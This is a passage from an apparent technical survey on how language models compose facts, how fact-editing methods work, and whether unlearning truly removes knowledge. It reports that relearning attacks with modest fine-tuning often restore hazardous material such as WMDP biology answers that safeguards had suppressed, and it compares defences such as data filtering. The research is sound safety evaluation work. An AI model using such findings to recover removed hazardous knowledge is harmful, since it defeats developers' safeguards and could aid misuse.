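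The same networks did learn to compare two facts they had never compared before. They could look up both values at once in the lower layers and compare them in the upper ones, so one copy of each fact was enough. This suggests that the failures in Allen-Zhu and Li's comparisons came more from how those models learned than from a fixed limit of transformers.

Tests on ordinary models can be misleading, because a model may have seen the song and the mother's name together. In a second study in 2024, Yang and colleagues removed questions that allowed such shortcuts and kept those for which the model knew both facts. The best models answered about 80% correctly when the intermediate answer was a country, but about 5% when it was a year. Mikita Balesni and colleagues avoided shortcuts by training models on invented facts in separate documents. The models could state each fact but did no better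 than chance at combining two of them without writing out the intermediate step. They could sometimes combine one invented fact with one they already knew.

Newer models are considerably better at combining facts from their original training. At the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported tests with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 answered about 10% of the two-step questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%, or 60% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. On three-step questions it scored 18% without filler and 34% with it, and on four-step questions every model was close to guessing. Newer models can answer many two-step questions in a single forward pass, but accuracy still falls quickly with each extra step.

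### Editing a fact and its consequences

Retraining a large model to change one fact takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed ways to edit the weights directly. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the weights in one layer so that the model associates a name with a new fact. If someone uses it to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model should also give Italy as the tower's country.

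In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues used 5,000 edits to test whether changing a fact in a language model also changes its answers to questions that follow from that fact. The models often gave the new answer when asked about the edited fact but not when asked the related questions. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than the methods that changed the weights. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found a similar gap the same year with questions that needed several facts. After edits with ROME or a related method, GPT-J gave the new fact more than 90% of the time but correctly answered fewer than 10% of the questions that depended on it. Before the edits, it had answered about 43% of such questions correctly.

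One reason is that a model may store the tower's country separately from its city, so changing the city leaves the country out of date. The model may also look up the same fact in different layers, depending on whether it needs the fact in the first or second step. Zhuoran Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that editing methods mostly changed the earlier layers, while questions with several steps also relied on later ones. Editing both gave better results on those questions.

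Zhong and colleagues instead kept the edited facts in a separate list. The model broke each question into smaller ones, wrote an answer to each, and checked it against the list before continuing. A new fact could then affect any conclusion the model worked out from it, with no change to the weights. However, every question required the model to generate more text and required several searches of the list.

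More recent methods try to get the same benefit by editing the weights. PropMEND, which Zeyu Leo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a second network to adjust each edit so that the model can also answer questions about the new fact's consequences. On Cohen and colleagues' test, it nearly doubled accuracy on questions whose answers weren't stated in the new fact. Its advantage was much smaller for people, places and relationships that hadn't appeared in the second network's training.

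## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or makes it costly to recover

*Unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge from a model's weights, whereas editing replaces one fact with another. The knowledge is usually removed because it is private, copyrighted or dangerous. A model that stops answering questions on a subject may have lost the information, or may still hold it in a form that takes more work to recover. We can't tell which from its answers alone, because models that haven't undergone unlearning also hold facts that they almost never state when asked.

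*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual formal goal of unlearning, which is to make the altered model indistinguishable from one retrained without the material. Retraining a large model is expensive, so practical methods only approximate this goal.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with Shannon's mutual information. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer completely if

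I(U(θ); Y) = 0

If the true date had been 1949 instead of 1948, the final weights would not be predictably different. Nobody can measure this directly for real facts, because that would require training many models on different histories.

### How unlearning changes a model

Some unlearning methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for instance by altering its input or activations (*K-Bench*, 2026). These methods can't remove anything from the weights. The others train the model further, using examples of what it should forget and examples of what it should keep.

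*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes three unlearning methods. Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on unwanted text, so that the model gives it a lower probability, and trains normally on other text. A second method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all next tokens whenever it reads unwanted text. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations towards a random direction on unwanted text and keeps them close to their original values on other text. All three change what the model does with certain inputs, but none directly penalises information that stays elsewhere in the weights.

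Lee and colleagues tested whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned something removes the knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When both received further training on Korean, the bilingual model regained the language much faster than the English-only model learned it.

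A third network, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three networks had behaved almost identically before the Korean training, so the difference in learning speed must have come from their weights.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

A model that answers correctly after being retrained on the facts it was supposed to forget may simply have learned them again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that don't help a model guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They retrained each model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Retraining could undo a general tendency to withhold the facts, but it couldn't teach the model the 157 answers.

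They mainly used Llama 3 8B, and tested RMU, gradient difference, and training on incorrect answers. The facts came from dated events, exam subjects, and WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for more hazardous knowledge. The model had learned all of these in its original training. Deeb and Roger measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

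The recovery rate was above 88% for every method, among versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. This rate doesn't subtract correct guesses. If the original model scored 80% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would still mean that about 82% of its accuracy above guessing had returned. On the dated events, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%.

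Two further experiments support the method. In the first, a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the test birthdays after retraining on the others, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In the second, the researchers stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the stored facts intact. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

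Unlearning worked better on birthdays that the model had learned in brief extra training. With gradient difference and incorrect answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy must also have been below 35%, close to the score of the model that never knew the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that such recent learning is superficial and easy to reverse, so tests on newly added facts may overstate how thorough unlearning is.

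A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because training on some problems also helps the model solve the rest.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Deeb and Roger tested the methods of 2024, but later studies found similar weaknesses. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that models often regained the most accuracy after retraining when they had been treated with the methods that looked most successful before it. In the model Zephyr-7B, RMU had reduced accuracy on the forgotten material almost to chance, and retraining raised it by 28 percentage points. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes cases in which forgotten content returned after training on text that didn't contain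 it. Since that text can't have taught the content again, the model must have kept it.

Some newer methods withstand retraining better. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) applied the same retraining after each of 50 unlearning runs. Retraining generally reversed only the unlearning that took place after the model's loss on other text had risen by 0.1%. This suggests that much of the apparent forgetting in other methods is general damage that a little training repairs.

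*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to pairs of models that scored almost the same before retraining. After retraining, the models with the paper's added protection scored lower. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), three passes of retraining raised a standard method's accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP from 26% to 51%, while a protected version stayed at 26%. With 60 retraining examples, the standard method reached 63% and the protected version 36%. The protection clearly helped, but some accuracy came back even in this small test, which provides little evidence of how the protection would hold up against an attacker with thousands of examples.

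### Models that never saw the material

Developers can also remove a subject from the data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on all the data and others without the documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject and no noticeable loss of other abilities.

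The researchers then trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of related scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. The contrast was even clearer with unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid a safeguard that works by scrambling activations on harmful text but didn't change the filtered models' scores. Training on unrelated text could uncover knowledge that a model already had, but the filtered models had little hidden knowledge.

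O'Brien and colleagues caution that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. It is less than 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens used in the original training, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood every attack. The models were weaker than others of their size, and the tests used multiple-choice questions on less hazardous material. Stronger attacks might recover more. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as writing toxic text.

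### Comparing recovery with learning from scratch

Deeb and Roger complained that the amount of retraining a model needs is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model regains a subject after 1,000 steps, the number doesn't show whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. A model that never learned the subject supplies the baseline:

relative cost = training needed to restore the knowledge ÷ training needed to teach it to a similar model that never had it

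*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using models with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. A model that learned biology and then underwent RMU needed 13 million tokens to match the original model's loss on biology articles. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well needed 92 million. The unlearned model needed only about 0.15 times as many tokens as these two models, so it had kept something that saved roughly 85% of the training.

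Comparisons of unlearned models with baselines depend on how completely the subject was removed from the baseline's training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data of models with 1.8 billion weights. A model that had unlearned medicine through RMU needed two-thirds as much retraining as a model trained without medical documents, but one-thirteenth as much as a model trained on data with individual medical words and phrases removed. Documents on other subjects often mention medicine in passing, so a model trained without medical documents may still learn some medicine.

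The baseline model must also be trained from scratch. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang (2026) found that image classifiers retrained from an already trained network kept features of the classes they were supposed to have forgotten.

In a hypothetical example, a company wants its model to forget the rules of a card game. It tests two unlearning methods and measures how much training each resulting model needs to answer 80% of questions about the game correctly.

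| Model (invented figures) | Training needed | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never taught the game | 100 million tokens | 1 |
| Unlearned with method A | 8 million tokens | 0.08 |
| Unlearned with method B | 96 million tokens | 0.96 |

Model A has kept something that reduces the training it needs by 92 million tokens. If repeated runs differ by 10 million tokens, the company can't detect any reduction for model B. The comparison works because the model that never learned the game gets the same lessons and has the same general skill with language, so these affect both amounts of training, much as in Aaronson's comparison of a task with and without a representation.

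Suppose someone invents a better training method, which teaches the game to a new model in 60 million tokens and restores it in model B in 6 million. Model B now needs 0.1 times as many tokens as a new model, down from 0.96, although nothing in model B has changed. The first test showed only that one training method couldn't use whatever knowledge of the game remained in model B.

### Why equal cost is not proof

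The best available evidence that a model has lost knowledge is that restoring it takes as much computation as teaching it to a model that never had it. Wrong answers are weaker evidence, because a model can give them while keeping the knowledge. Getting the right answer with a powerful decoder is also weak evidence that the knowledge remains, because the decoder may work out the answer by itself. Comparing computation isn't conclusive either, because no one can try every way of recovering information, an average over many facts can hide a few that are easy to restore, and how fast a network learns depends on more than what it knows.

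In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made medical knowledge harder to recover than it is after filtering alone. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals during training, also trained the model to predict some of those documents badly. At about a billion weights, a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. A model trained with both methods needed 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many.

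Suppression may have removed some medical knowledge that the filter missed. But a model with finer filtering needed only 0.23 million tokens, so much of the extra retraining probably comes from an obstacle to learning. The same kind of obstacle could make a model that still has the knowledge as slow to retrain as one that never had it. The test is also imperfect because a hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, is too little to teach much medicine. Part of what the models learned was probably the style of medical papers.

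Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that two versions of a network can give identical outputs and contain the same information, yet learn at different speeds. They modified the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, without removing any information, so that it relearned more slowly than the filtered one. They also modified the filtered model so that it learned its training questions about as fast as the original unfiltered model.

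Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance once researchers account for this, but their evidence is too limited to establish that conclusion. On questions outside the retraining set, the faster filtered model reached 54%, compared with 60% for the original unfiltered model. The runs also lasted only 293 steps, compared with O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000. Still, the result shows that a difference in relearning speed doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in stored information.

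Rosati and colleagues also describe a model with a single weight that can keep a fact completely and still be slow to relearn it. Suppose the weight starts at zero and the fact is a label, either +1 or −1. One training step moves the weight halfway to the label, to +0.5 or −0.5. Five more steps on harmless examples, which are labeled zero, each halve the weight, leaving about +0.016 or −0.016. The model's output is now close to zero for either label. Retraining it to within 0.1 of the label takes four steps, the same as for a model never trained on the label. But anyone who inspects the weight can still read the label from its sign without retraining.
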